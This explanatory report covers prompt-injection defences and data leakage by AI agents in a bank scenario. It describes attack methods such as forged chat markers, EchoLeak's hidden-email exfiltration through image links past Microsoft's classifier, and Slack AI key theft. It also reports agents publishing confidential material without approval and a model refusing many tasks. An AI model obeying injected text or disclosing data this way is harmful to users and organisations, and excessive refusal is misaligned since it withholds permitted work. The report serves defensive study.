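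Zhan and colleagues compared the two encodings on the same attacks. Spelling out the markers adds 7 to 33 tokens to the prompt, which might have its own effect, so their control kept the real markers and added the same number of tokens elsewhere. Compared with this control, spelling out the markers lowered attack success by 39 to 66 percentage points on Llama 3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B, but by only 8 points on Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B could still recognise the forged message by reasoning about its text, and the reduction grew to 50 points when the researchers suppressed that reasoning.

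An attacker can partly get around the repair by using ordinary tokens whose embeddings lie close to the marker's. Zhan and colleagues found such tokens for three of the four model families. The standard tokenizer setting for this repair also covers only the tokens that a configuration file declares special. Among the 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, 255 use configurations in which the setting misses the markers for tool output, which carries most of the untrusted text an agent receives.

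### Changing the embeddings

Two designs encode a token's origin in its embedding. Instructional Segment Embedding (2025) adds a learned list of numbers to each token's embedding, with a different list for each role. ASIDE (2026) rotates the embedding of every token that counts as data. For an embedding with only two numbers, a quarter turn would change (3, 1) into (−1, 3). The rotation loses no information, but the model now receives one embedding for "send" in Dana's request and a different one for "send" in the email.

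These marks appear on every token, and the sender can't change them by writing in a different style, so they address role confusion directly. However, training still determines what the model does with the mark, so a model could detect that a sentence came from an email and follow it anyway.

### Learned attention gates

Shilov and colleagues' own design, released in October 2026, changes how much the model draws on untrusted text. Each layer of a model runs many attention calculations in parallel, called heads. Some heads help the model follow instructions, while others help it copy or compare text. Reducing the attention that the instruction-following heads give to the email might therefore stop the assistant from obeying the email while still letting it write a summary.

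Their software labels each token as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat template. By default the system message, the user's request and the model's own output count as trusted, and tool results count as untrusted. Every head then gets a small table of gates, one for each combination of labels. For one head, the attention weight on position *j* becomes

αⱼ = gⱼ exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ gᵢ exp(sᵢ)

- *sⱼ* is the head's ordinary score for position *j*.
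- *gⱼ* is the gate, a number between 0 and 1, which depends on the label of position *j* and the label of the position doing the reading.
- The sum in the denominator covers every position that the head can read, so the weights still add up to one.

Suppose an attention head gives equal scores to one trusted and one untrusted token. Without gates, each gets a weight of 0.5. With gates of 1 for the trusted token and 0.1 for the untrusted one, the weights become 1/1.1 and 0.1/1.1, or about 0.91 and 0.09.

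Training changes only the gates. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each, so nine gates per head add up to 46,080 gates, compared with 70 billion parameters in the model itself. The next table compares the gated models with SecAlign. The attack rows show the highest success rate among trained attackers that see only the model's responses. The exam rows show scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, with five worked examples in the prompt.

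| Test | No defence | SecAlign | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, gpt-oss-20b | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Attack success, Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |
| Exam score, gpt-oss-20b | 68% | 59% | 67% |
| Exam score, Llama 3.3 70B | 56% | 16% | 55% |

These are the best results against adaptive attacks among the repairs described here, but the low attack rates may overstate how well the gates work. The attacker trained against the gated gpt-oss-20b succeeded so rarely during training (3.2 per cent) that it had little to learn from. An attacker trained on the SecAlign version did better against the gates. And when Shilov and colleagues gave an attack full access to the model's internals, it still reached a 50 per cent success rate, though it needed about three times as much computation.

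The gates also don't meet the conditions for a guarantee. Their values can approach zero but never reach it, so the email still contributes something to every head's sum. Pant and colleagues' inseparability theorem doesn't cover architectures that block this contribution completely, but the gates only reduce it.

### What separation costs

Retraining causes some of the measured loss of ability. Llama retrained with SecAlign kept nearly all of its ability when a prompt contained only a question. But when Shilov and colleagues put one worked example before each school maths problem, it scored 2 per cent, compared with 93.7 per cent for the original model. They suspect that training on single requests taught the model habits that failed on other formats.

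ASIDE did worst at agent work. Shilov and colleagues' version completed 10 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style jobs that need tools, and scored near zero on three other agent benchmarks because it couldn't produce usable tool calls. They had trained it on similarly narrow data, so it isn't clear how much of the failure comes from rotating the embeddings. The gates, trained on similar data, caused little or no loss in most tests, which suggests that a model can keep sources apart without losing this much performance.

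Even a model trained to separate instructions from data perfectly would ignore some instructions it should follow. The default labels make all four of Dana's sources untrusted, including the staff handbook, so the model would ignore the handbook's 200-word limit on channel posts. The bank could label the handbook as trusted, but then anyone able to edit it could instruct the assistant. Dana might also want to say "work through the checklist in this file", which deliberately gives a document some authority over the task. With only two labels, the bank can't give a document authority over a post's length without also giving it authority over the recipients.

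The labels help even less with confidentiality, because they put the takeover file and the HR note in the same group. The bank could label the HR note separately and close every gate on it when the assistant writes for Priya, but closing the gates completely would have much the same effect as leaving the note out of the prompt. The bank could also state in the prompt who may see what, but it would then be relying on the model to comply.

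### Results for current commercial models

Developers publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99 per cent for robustness to direct injection and 97.13 per cent for indirect injection, which arrives in outside content such as the emails an assistant reads. OpenAI's earlier card for GPT-5.6 had a similar gap. According to the security company NeuralTrust, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 on known attacks through connected services and 0.910 on a harder test with search and function calls.

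Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports a browsing test in which attacks succeeded 2.64 per cent of the time. A safeguard called auto mode reduced this to zero. Of the 29 successful attacks, 21 were against an older model that takes over when Fable's safety filters flag a request. A deployer who looks up the new model's rate may therefore be relying on the old model for part of the work. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since released newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Anthropic's successor that month in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

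An attack success rate measured on one kind of work may be a poor guide to the rate on another. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, no attack succeeded in a constrained coding environment. In another setting, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time. With extra safeguards, the figure for 200 attempts was 57.1 per cent.

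### From one document to a thousand

A low rate per document can still add up. If each hostile document succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success among *n* hostile documents is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each hostile document independently has probability *p* of succeeding, the assistant resists all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a success rate of 0.1 per cent and 1,000 hostile documents, that chance is about 63 per cent. If GPT-6 Sol's 97.13 per cent meant a 2.87 per cent chance per hostile document, the risk would be about 50 per cent with 24 documents and about 95 per cent with 100.

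The formula counts only hostile documents. If the bank's assistants read 10,000 documents a day and one in 1,000 is hostile, they will take 100 days to read 1,000 hostile ones.

Treating attempts as independent is also only an approximation, and it fits the Opus 4.6 figures poorly. If each attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would reach 98 per cent by the 20th attempt. The measured figure was still only 78.6 per cent at the 200th. Some test scenarios probably gave way quickly, while others resisted almost any number of attempts.

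An extreme case shows that the error can go in either direction. Suppose one wording in 1,000 always works and the rest never do, so the average success rate is 0.1 per cent. An attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it 1,000 times has a 0.1 per cent chance of success. If the attacker instead picks a wording at random for each email, the chance that at least one works is 63 per cent. An attacker who can first test wordings on the same model will find the one that works and need only one email.

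### Whether a small risk is good enough

Bank employees sometimes fall for fraudulent emails, and the bank responds with training, spending limits and insurance rather than by banning email. One can argue that the bank should treat an assistant the same way once its error rate is low enough, and the rates have been falling. Shilov and colleagues describe frontier models as substantially harder to attack than before, and in June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. If the worst outcome is a bad draft that Dana will read before sending, an attack success rate of 0.1 per cent may well be acceptable.

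The comparison with employees is weak, however, because a text that works on one copy of the assistant is likely to work on many others, whereas a fraudulent email that fools Dana may not fool Lee. Nasr and colleagues also write that an evaluation can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

That objection is decisive for a compliance boundary. If the assistant can post the takeover file in a public channel, the client will want to know what prevented it from doing so, and telling them that it resists 99.9 per cent of attacks doesn't answer the question. Better training is still worth having because it reduces how often an attack leads to an attempted post, but the bank also needs a rule outside the model to block the post.

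## Whose permissions the agent uses, and where they are checked

Software outside the model can block a bad post only if it can identify whose authority the assistant is using and what that authority covers. The bank's systems already check permissions at several points during Dana's request.

1. Dana signs in, and the bank's identity service verifies that the person is Dana.
2. The assistant obtains a token, a piece of data that it attaches to its requests to show what it may do. The service that issues the token sets its limits.
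3. The model asks to open the takeover file. If the bank has installed a policy check between the model and its tools, that check permits or refuses the call.
4. The document server reads the token, consults its access control list and delivers the file. The HR system, the intranet and the mail server do likewise with their own material.
5. The assistant submits the summary, and the chat server checks that the token allows posting in that channel.
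6. Priya opens the channel, and the chat server checks that Priya is a member.

Step 1 is authentication, which establishes who someone is. The later steps are authorisation, which determines what that person may do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and argues that a system should authorise every tool call separately, instead of relying on a broad credential issued at the start. In Dana's case, the last check before Priya reads about the analyst's leave is step 6, which protects the channel but not the HR note.

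### Three ways to give an agent access

The outcome of step 4 depends on whose name is in the token. The bank could use one service account, a login that belongs to software, for every employee's requests. That account would need access to everything any employee might ask about. The document server couldn't distinguish requests made for Dana from those made for Priya, so the assistant's software would have to decide what each of them may see. If a stranger's email hijacked the assistant, the hijacked assistant could open anything the account can, whichever employee it was working for.

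The assistant could instead use Dana's login, which is called impersonation. The servers' usual checks then work again, because Priya's assistant can't open the takeover file if Priya can't. But a hijacked assistant could reach everything Dana can reach, including files unrelated to the task, and could send messages as Dana. Services also often log an agent's actions exactly as if the user had taken them, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards. If the HR system records that Dana opened the analyst's note at 10:14, an investigator can't tell whether Dana read it or the assistant fetched it on instructions from a stranger's email.

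With delegation, the assistant has its own identity, and the token names both Dana, who granted the authority, and the assistant, which is using it. OAuth, the usual standard for such tokens, can record the two in separate fields. The server can then require both that Dana is allowed to open the file and that the token covers it.

| Credential | What the HR system's log shows | What a hijacked assistant could reach |
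|---|---|---|
| Service account | The assistant opened the note | Everything the account can open, for any employee |
| Dana's login | Dana opened the note | Everything Dana can open or do |
| Delegated token | The assistant opened the note for Dana | Only what Dana may do and the token also covers |

Delegation is the best of these for a bank, which can adopt it without waiting for new standards. South thinks existing OAuth methods work well when an agent uses one organisation's internal tools while the user is present. They may not be enough when an agent works across organisations, runs for hours unattended or serves several people at once.

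How much delegation helps depends on how narrow the token is. Ideally, Dana's assistant would get a token that covers only four named documents and one channel, and that expires when the task ends. Surapani and colleagues note that an ordinary OAuth permission such as "read files" doesn't specify the documents, purpose or recipients. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can carry these details, but a person or system still has to work them out from the instruction "summarise the week's material".

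Some systems described by Zhou and Zhang use software to match permissions to the meaning of the task. Others use token formats in which cryptography lets a holder add restrictions but never remove them. The cryptography can't correct a grant that was too broad to begin with.

Even a token with only the permissions the task needs would let the assistant post the HR note in the channel, because the task requires both reading the note and posting. *Bounded Agents* (2026) identifies this as a gap in the delegation standards, which don't restrict how an agent may combine its permissions. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar criticism of attribute-based access control, which bases decisions on facts such as the user's department and the type of document. Its rules can be detailed, but the system evaluates each access separately.

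### The confused deputy

The problem of programs using their authority for the wrong party is much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in the system directory, so the company had given it permission to write to any file in that directory.

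The directory also contained the company's billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write to that file, found that it did, and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds problems with each. The compiler could refuse file names in the system directory, but some users may have a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse the name of the billing file, but the directory holds other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The underlying problem is that the compiler gets authority from both the user and the company and "has no way to keep them apart".

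Tymshare then added a system call that let the compiler specify which of its two authorities it was using. A request to write debugging output to the billing file under the user's authority would now fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the rules for opening a file were growing more complex. The last time Hardy wrote them down, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

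Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise their holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing the file's name. A user without access to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for that file.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the agent version with a set *R* of permitted pairs, each consisting of a party and a resource. An agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a resource and

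(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R

The problem arises when the agent is allowed to access a resource but the user who asked is not. The framework's example is an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the HR database, but the agent does because it also performs administrative tasks. At the bank, Priya could get the takeover file this way from an assistant that uses a service account. Impersonation and delegation both prevent this, as long as the servers enforce Priya's own permissions.

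They don't prevent the version with the stranger's email. If the email gets the assistant to open the HR note, this doesn't meet the formal definition, because Dana is the signed-in user and may read the note. Surapani and colleagues still count prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, because outside text directs how the assistant uses the user's authority. This seems right, since the stranger can then use permissions that only Dana has.

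Capabilities would help somewhat. If Dana gave the agent capabilities for only four documents and one channel, it could not open a fifth document named in an email. But Tymshare's fix relied on a programmer who knew which line of the compiler wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, and could attach the right authority to each. A model that reads Dana's request and the stranger's email in one sequence has no separate lines of code for the two. The agent would also still hold capabilities for both the HR note and the channel.

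### Filtering retrieval by the user's permissions

Many assistants search for material instead of opening files that the user names. The software finds passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Some related passages may be ones the user isn't allowed to read, so a search for "March closing" on Priya's behalf could turn up the takeover file. Before it builds the prompt, the software therefore has to exclude everything that Priya doesn't have permission to read.

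This filter excludes nothing for Dana, who may read all four sources, and it doesn't consider who will read the answer. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) retells a scenario from the OpenID Foundation's white paper in which a chief financial officer puts an agent in a Slack channel. A junior analyst asks about the quarter's compensation budget. The agent retrieves the executive salary schedules with the officer's permissions and answers in the channel, so everyone there learns what the chief executive earns. Kolhe leads product strategy for AI agents at Okta, which sells products for this problem, but the scenario doesn't depend on any product. South reports that no popular protocol supports an agent shared by people with different permissions.

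One solution is to filter by everyone who will see the answer. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes such a rule for an assistant's memory of past conversations, and it works equally well for files. An item may enter the prompt only if

V ⊆ A

where *V* is the set of people who can see the current conversation and *A* is the set of people who may see the item. In the team channel, *V* is Dana, Lee, Omar and Priya. For the takeover file, *A* is only Dana and Lee, so the file stays out, and the HR note stays out for the same reason. The handbook and the conference email can enter. In a private conversation *V* contains only Dana, and all four sources pass. If the software can't establish who is present, it admits only public material.

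In a test with 79 synthetic scenarios, no forbidden item entered a prompt. As Liu acknowledges, this follows from the rule's construction, so the test shows only that the software implements the rule correctly. The rule blocks more than it needs to. If Lee and Omar each learn the closing date from the assistant in separate private conversations, the assistant can't use either record when it talks to both of them.

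A more important gap appears if Dana types the request in a private chat and the assistant posts the answer to a channel with four members. *V* contains only Dana when the assistant reads the files, so everything enters the prompt. Liu makes no claims about the safety of actions such as this post. The bank would have to apply the rule to the destination from the start, or have software work out who may read the finished text and compare that with the channel's membership.

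Accounts differ on when the breach occurs. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) holds that an authorised agent may have a secret, and that the violation occurs only when the secret reaches someone who may not have it. Liu counts a failure as soon as a forbidden item enters the prompt. The first view fits ordinary office life better, since nobody objects when Dana knows about the leave and keeps quiet. Liu's view is easier to audit, because the bank can compare a list of documents with a list of viewers before the model runs. Under the first view, the bank has to judge whether a particular summary reveals what the note says.

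### Permissions that go out of date

Hardy observes that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when someone later gave the compiler an extra permission. The same can happen to agents through what Surapani and colleagues call tool-set drift, in which an organisation approves an agent that reads calendars, and the agent later gains access to email, files or payments without any change to its code. The bank may have allowed the assistant to read HR notes when it could reply only to Dana. If someone then adds a tool for posting in channels, the original approval no longer covers what the assistant can do with the notes. Surapani and colleagues recommend a fresh approval whenever an agent gains a tool or a tool's description changes.

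Permissions can also change while an agent is running. According to *Bounded Agents*, the standard delegation methods decide whether an agent may act for a user when they issue the token. If Lee later leaves the deal team, a server that relies on that decision will keep giving Lee's assistant the takeover file until the token expires. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a permission change during a long task must interrupt the agents already at work.

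Getting a revocation message to every system is difficult. South describes the Shared Signals Framework, a protocol that can send revocations almost immediately, and suggests limiting the number of operations per credential in case a revocation arrives late. With a limit of ten file reads, for instance, a delayed revocation could expose at most ten more files.

But even immediate revocation doesn't remove what the assistant has already read. If it opened the takeover file at ten, cancelling the token at noon prevents it from opening the file again, but the text remains in the history that the model receives at every step. To fully end Lee's access after the departure, the bank would have to end the session or delete from the history both the file and everything the assistant wrote based on it.

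Even current permissions may be broader than the task requires. Surapani and colleagues favour just-in-time permissions, which the system grants only when a tool call needs them. Asking the user to approve each call would not work well, because people who face hundreds of prompts start approving them by reflex. In an example from South, a marketing analyst tells an agent to reallocate an advertising budget, and the agent makes hundreds of calls within seconds. South suggests using a written policy for routine calls and asking a person only about unusual ones.

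### Slack AI, August 2024

Slack AI answers employees' questions about messages in Slack, a workplace chat service. According to PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, Slack AI searched the employee's private channels and all public channels, including those the employee had never joined.

In the security company's demonstration, an employee stored an API key, which is a password for software, in a private channel. An attacker who had an ordinary account in the same workspace, but never had access to that channel, posted an instruction in a public channel with no other members. When the employee later asked Slack AI for the key, the search put both messages into one context window. The answer included a link that would send the key to the attacker if the employee clicked it.

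The answer cited only the private channel, so the employee had no indication that anyone else's message had affected it. In another demonstration, which produced a phishing link, the citation pointed to the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were fairly random.

PromptArmor reported the problem on 14 August 2024. On 19 August Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient, because every member of a workspace can search its public channels and "this is intended behavior". The reply was correct about read permissions, since the employee was allowed to read both messages. But Slack AI had no effective check to stop a message in a public channel from affecting how it handled a message in a private one, or to stop the link from leaking the key.

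PromptArmor published its account on 20 August. Slack (2024) announced that it had deployed a patch the same day and had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. It said that, in very limited circumstances, someone with an account in the workspace could "phish users for certain data". Slack didn't explain in the announcement what the patch changed. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* adds that Slack did not directly confirm that it had fixed the issue PromptArmor described. Customers therefore couldn't tell whether Slack had separated public from private text or only blocked that kind of link.

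By the time PromptArmor published its report, Slack AI had also begun to use uploaded files in its answers. PromptArmor warned, without having tested it, that an attacker might no longer need an account, because an employee could upload an outside document containing the attacker's instruction.

### EchoLeak, 2025

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their mailboxes, files, internal sites and chat history, let an outsider obtain internal data. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the account of Aim Labs, the research group that found the flaw. An attacker sent an employee an email with hidden instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, its search could retrieve the email along with internal files. Copilot then put sensitive details from its context window into an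 image's address, and the employee's browser sent them out when it tried to load the image. The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything.

Microsoft guarded against this kind of attack with a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a browser rule that limited the sites from which the page could load images. Aim Labs got past all three. The email was hard for the classifier to recognise as an attack because it read like guidance for its human recipient.

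The permission check passed here as well. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes Copilot as having read access to whatever the employee could read, which included both the internal files and the outsider's email in the employee's mailbox. Nothing reliably prevented that email from directing how Copilot used the files, and the checks on outgoing data were incomplete. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy. Ravia calls it an "LLM scope violation" and compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged one to fetch things for it.

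Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both made it public on 11 June. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public record of the flaw, lists no known exploitation. It gives two severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. They differ partly because only Microsoft scored the damage as extending beyond the security authority of the vulnerable component.

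Microsoft has not published a full description of the fix. Reddy and Gujral write that its patches reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using external communications in certain contexts, and that Copilot now strips some kinds of links and embedded images from external content. Excluding external communications would restore a boundary between outsiders' text and internal files, but Copilot would then also ignore legitimate emails from clients.

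In a July article that doesn't mention EchoLeak, Microsoft (2025) writes that indirect prompt injection relies on the application having the same access as the user. It recommends finer permissions and sensitivity labels, which can keep Copilot from summarising certain files. Ravia believes that no administrator's setting could have prevented EchoLeak. Both statements can be true, because labels could have kept the most sensitive files out of Copilot's context window, but the attack would still have worked on whatever remained there. A delegated token would have had much the same effect, and would also have produced a log that named both Copilot and the employee.

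Kolhe groups EchoLeak with three other flaws from 2025 and argues that in all of them the system checked whether the user could access the data but not whether every recipient could. The ServiceNow flaw doesn't fit this description, because it was a failure of authentication that let an attacker impersonate any user with only an email address. Kolhe proposes retrieving only what everyone in a shared workspace may see, but this wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, because the employee was the only visible participant and was allowed to see everything. To catch the leak, the software would have had to treat the server behind the image address as a recipient.

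Willison (2025), in a note on Ravia's article, attributes such attacks to a combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. An organisation can have a good reason to grant each of these, and a check that covers one permission at a time will approve them all. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classifies eleven real attacks on agents by the security principles they violated. All eleven involved a failure to control where information went, while only about half involved excessive permissions.

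## Disclosures that happen without an attacker

EchoLeak depended on a hostile email, but Dana's assistant could reveal the analyst's medical leave when asked for an ordinary summary. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a joint study by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea, points out that much earlier research on leaks concerned attacks, although agents can also expose sensitive data while carrying out harmless requests. Defences against prompt injection don't help here because nothing in the prompt is hostile.

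### Contextual integrity

The access list for the HR note determines whether Lee may open it, but not whether Dana may tell Lee that the team needs cover in March. Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004, addresses such questions. It holds that a flow of information is proper if it follows the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. The theory describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which the sender passes it on.

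| | HR sends the note to Dana | The assistant posts the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Human resources | Dana's assistant |
| Recipient | Dana | Lee, Omar and Priya |
| Subject | The analyst | The analyst |
| Type | Medical leave | Medical leave |
| Terms | Dana will use it to arrange cover | None that the analyst or HR agreed to |

The post concerns the same person and the same fact as the note, but it reaches new people under different terms. Changing one row can make a flow proper or improper. If Dana tells Lee only that the team needs cover in March, the type changes from medical to scheduling information, which most offices would accept. If the analyst has asked Dana to let everyone know, the terms change and the full post may be fine. The note's access list is the same in all these cases because it records only a document and the people who may open it.

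The theory doesn't specify the norms, which are mostly unwritten and differ between workplaces. Anyone testing an agent has to decide beforehand which disclosures count as wrong, so a leak rate partly measures how closely the agent's disclosures match the test designers' judgment of what is acceptable.

A leak rate also means little without a measure of how much work the agent got done. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, state the goal of a privacy defence as

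minimise Disc(O, R), subject to Util(O) ≥ γ

- *O* is everything the agent outputs, and *R* is the set of sensitive records.
- *Disc* measures how much the outputs reveal about the records, including by paraphrase and by implication.
- *Util* measures how well the agent completed its legitimate tasks, and *γ* is the lowest acceptable score.

Without the second condition, an assistant that never posted anything would be the best possible one.

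### Leak rates in office tasks

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, introduces a benchmark based on this theory. The benchmark uses synthetic data to simulate office work in which an agent has to use internal material on a user's behalf. According to LeadDev, a publication for software managers, it has 125 tasks, and violation rates ranged from 16 to 51 per cent.

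In one task, the agent had to negotiate the renewal of a software contract. It correctly told the vendor about the company's current usage and competitors' offers. But it also disclosed the company's negotiating tactics, its contingency budget and a planned acquisition that would require more licences.

All of those facts were relevant to the task. An agent that doesn't know the budget can't judge which price to accept, and one that doesn't know about the acquisition may negotiate for too few licences. So the agent has to use the facts when it decides what to write but leave them out of the message. Software that removed them from the prompt would prevent the leak but also make the agent a worse negotiator. At the bank, Dana may likewise want the assistant to plan around the leave when it drafts a project schedule, but not to give the reason for the gap.

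LeadDev reports that agents which completed more of the work often committed more violations, and that extra computation made the problem worse. Asking an agent to be thorough also increased leakage. This is plausible because a thorough reply contains more facts, and many of the facts available in these tasks were ones the recipient shouldn't have.

Some models leak less because they complete fewer tasks. UKP Lab, a language-technology group at the Technical University of Darmstadt, compared models on the AgentCIBench benchmark and found only one, Claude Opus 4.7, that was both capable and careful. GPT-5.4 also leaked comparatively little, but mainly because it refused 41.9 per cent of the time. If a model refuses that share of its tasks and leaks in 10 per cent of all tasks, it leaks in about 17 per cent of the tasks it attempts (10 divided by 58.1). A bank that rewords its requests until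 the assistant stops refusing should expect a rate closer to 17 per cent, or higher if the refused tasks were the riskier ones.

Shim and colleagues review several other benchmarks, which look at different parts of an agent's work. PrivacyLens compares models' answers about whether a disclosure would be proper with what they do when they have tools and a task. It found that models could identify a privacy norm and then break it. A bank that asks the assistant about its privacy rules would therefore learn little about how it behaves at work.

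AgentDAM gives agents tasks on websites and measures whether they use only the personal data each task requires, which is called data minimisation. This is a stricter test than looking for secrets in the final answer, because an agent can type an unnecessary detail into a form along the way. SPILLAGE covers disclosures in which the agent writes nothing. For instance, if an assistant filters a hotel site for wheelchair-accessible rooms, the click gives the site information about the guest.

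CIMemories tests agents that remember facts about a user from earlier conversations. The same fact can be necessary in one task and improper in another, so a fixed label of "private" or "public" would be wrong for some tasks. The assistant may need to account for the analyst's leave when it plans next month's rota, but should not mention it in a reference for the analyst's next employer. Memory creates more chances for a mistake, because a fact Dana mentioned once can enter the prompt for an unrelated task months later.

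### Access rules written into the prompt

The bank could put its access rules into the system message, for example "Only Dana and Omar may learn about HR notes." This takes almost no work, and it can express distinctions that an access list can't, such as permission to mention the dates of the leave but not the reason. Shim and colleagues cite PrivacyLens as finding that privacy instructions reduce improper disclosure but don't eliminate it, even in the leading models of the time.

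The rule works only if the model notices that it applies, knows the facts it depends on and carries it out correctly. The prompt may leave out those facts. For example, the model can't apply a rule about who may learn something to a channel post unless it is also told who reads the channel.

An agent's failure to notice that a rule applies is harder to fix. Shim and colleagues examine a very explicit rule that an earlier project, SPR, produced by repeatedly testing and improving a prompt. Whenever the agent receives a request for information, it must check who is asking, ask the data subject for consent, and wait for a reply from that person's own account. Against the attacks SPR had found, agents with this prompt leaked only 1.9 to 3.0 per cent of the sensitive items.

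Shim and colleagues then tried three other ways of getting the information, none of which used prompt injection, and the agents leaked 43.8 to 75.6 per cent. In one scenario, an agent's user holds a man's mental health diagnosis, and the man's former wife wants it. She creates a shared page for professional notes and leaves a section blank for the agent's user. The agent fills it in and includes details of the man's health. The consent steps never start because the agent treats the page as joint work, not a request for information.

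Those requests came from people trying to extract secrets, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. But a well-meaning colleague could create exactly the same page, so the weakness doesn't depend on bad intentions. When Dana requests a summary of the week, no one has asked for the HR note, so a rule that begins "when someone asks about an HR matter" might never apply.

### Cyberhaven's publishing test

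In November 2026 the data security company Cyberhaven reported that agents had disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 simulated business tasks. According to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026), each agent had to prepare and publish a report on six months of product performance in a copy of a marketing department's working environment. The internal documents it received contained relevant information but also confidential board materials and customer data.

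Cyberhaven tested five models, which 商傳媒's *資安研究曝 AI Agent 執勤漏洞 近九成測試恐洩露機密* (2026), a Taiwanese press report, lists as DeepSeek, Kimi K3, Qwen, Claude and OpenAI's GPT-6.1. The three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, disclosed confidential information in 57 of their 60 runs. That leaves disclosures in 30 of 40 runs, or 75 per cent, for Claude and GPT-6.1. In 16 of the open-weight models' runs, an entire confidential file became public. In other disclosures, the agent took facts from a confidential record and included them in new text, which a control that only blocks the release of marked files would miss.

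The agents often identified the material as confidential during the task and then published it anyway, much like the models in PrivacyLens. It is less clear whether they had been told to keep it confidential. 商傳媒 writes that the prompts explicitly required this, while Business Quarter mentions only that the sensitive documents were identified as confidential. If the prompts did require it, the agents disobeyed an instruction; if not, they failed to infer that they shouldn't publish the material, as most employees would from the word "confidential" on a board paper.

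Asking the user for permission did little to prevent disclosures. Cyberhaven programmed its simulated user to tell the agents to use their own judgement, which makes the test harsher than working for a careful manager. But in 69 of the 87 disclosures the agent never raised the relevant material with the user, so a user who refused every time could have prevented at most the other 18. In 54 cases the agent published before the user had replied. An approval step protects the bank only if software outside the model holds the post until Dana answers. That software also has to show Dana the actual text, because the agent's description may omit the problem.

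The basic count of disclosures appears sound. Software classified the outcomes, and people who reviewed 29 of the runs confirmed that confidential information had become public in all of them. They agreed with the software's full classification in 26. If the 29 were chosen at random from the disclosures, the true share of false alarms is probably below 10 per cent.

It is unclear how far the result applies elsewhere, because Cyberhaven used one simulated company and one task, which combined secret material with publication to the whole world. An assistant that summarises files for a single manager would have far fewer opportunities to disclose anything improperly. Cyberhaven also has a commercial interest in the result, as it announced a product called Agentic Data Security on 5 November, the same month (Cyberhaven, 2026). The experiment did not include the product, so the 87 disclosures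 are evidence of a problem but not evidence that the product would solve it.

### Screenshots on GitHub

A similar failure has happened at real companies. Programmers who use a coding agent often ask it to change how a page looks and to attach before-and-after screenshots so colleagues can review the change. *PixelLeak*, published in September 2026 by the security software company Glow, reports more than 13,000 internal images that developers at over 300 organisations had exposed this way on the code-sharing site GitHub.

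*Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (Heaton, 2026) traces the disclosures to a limitation of GitHub's command-line program, which could add text to a proposed code change but couldn't attach a picture. A person would get around this by dragging the picture into a browser window, which an agent working from the command line can't do. The agents therefore created new public repositories, put the screenshots there and linked to them from the private discussion. The screenshots included customer billing records and an internal payments console. When Glow reproduced the problem, the agent's recorded reasoning was that it had to host the images elsewhere, "so I created a new public repo".

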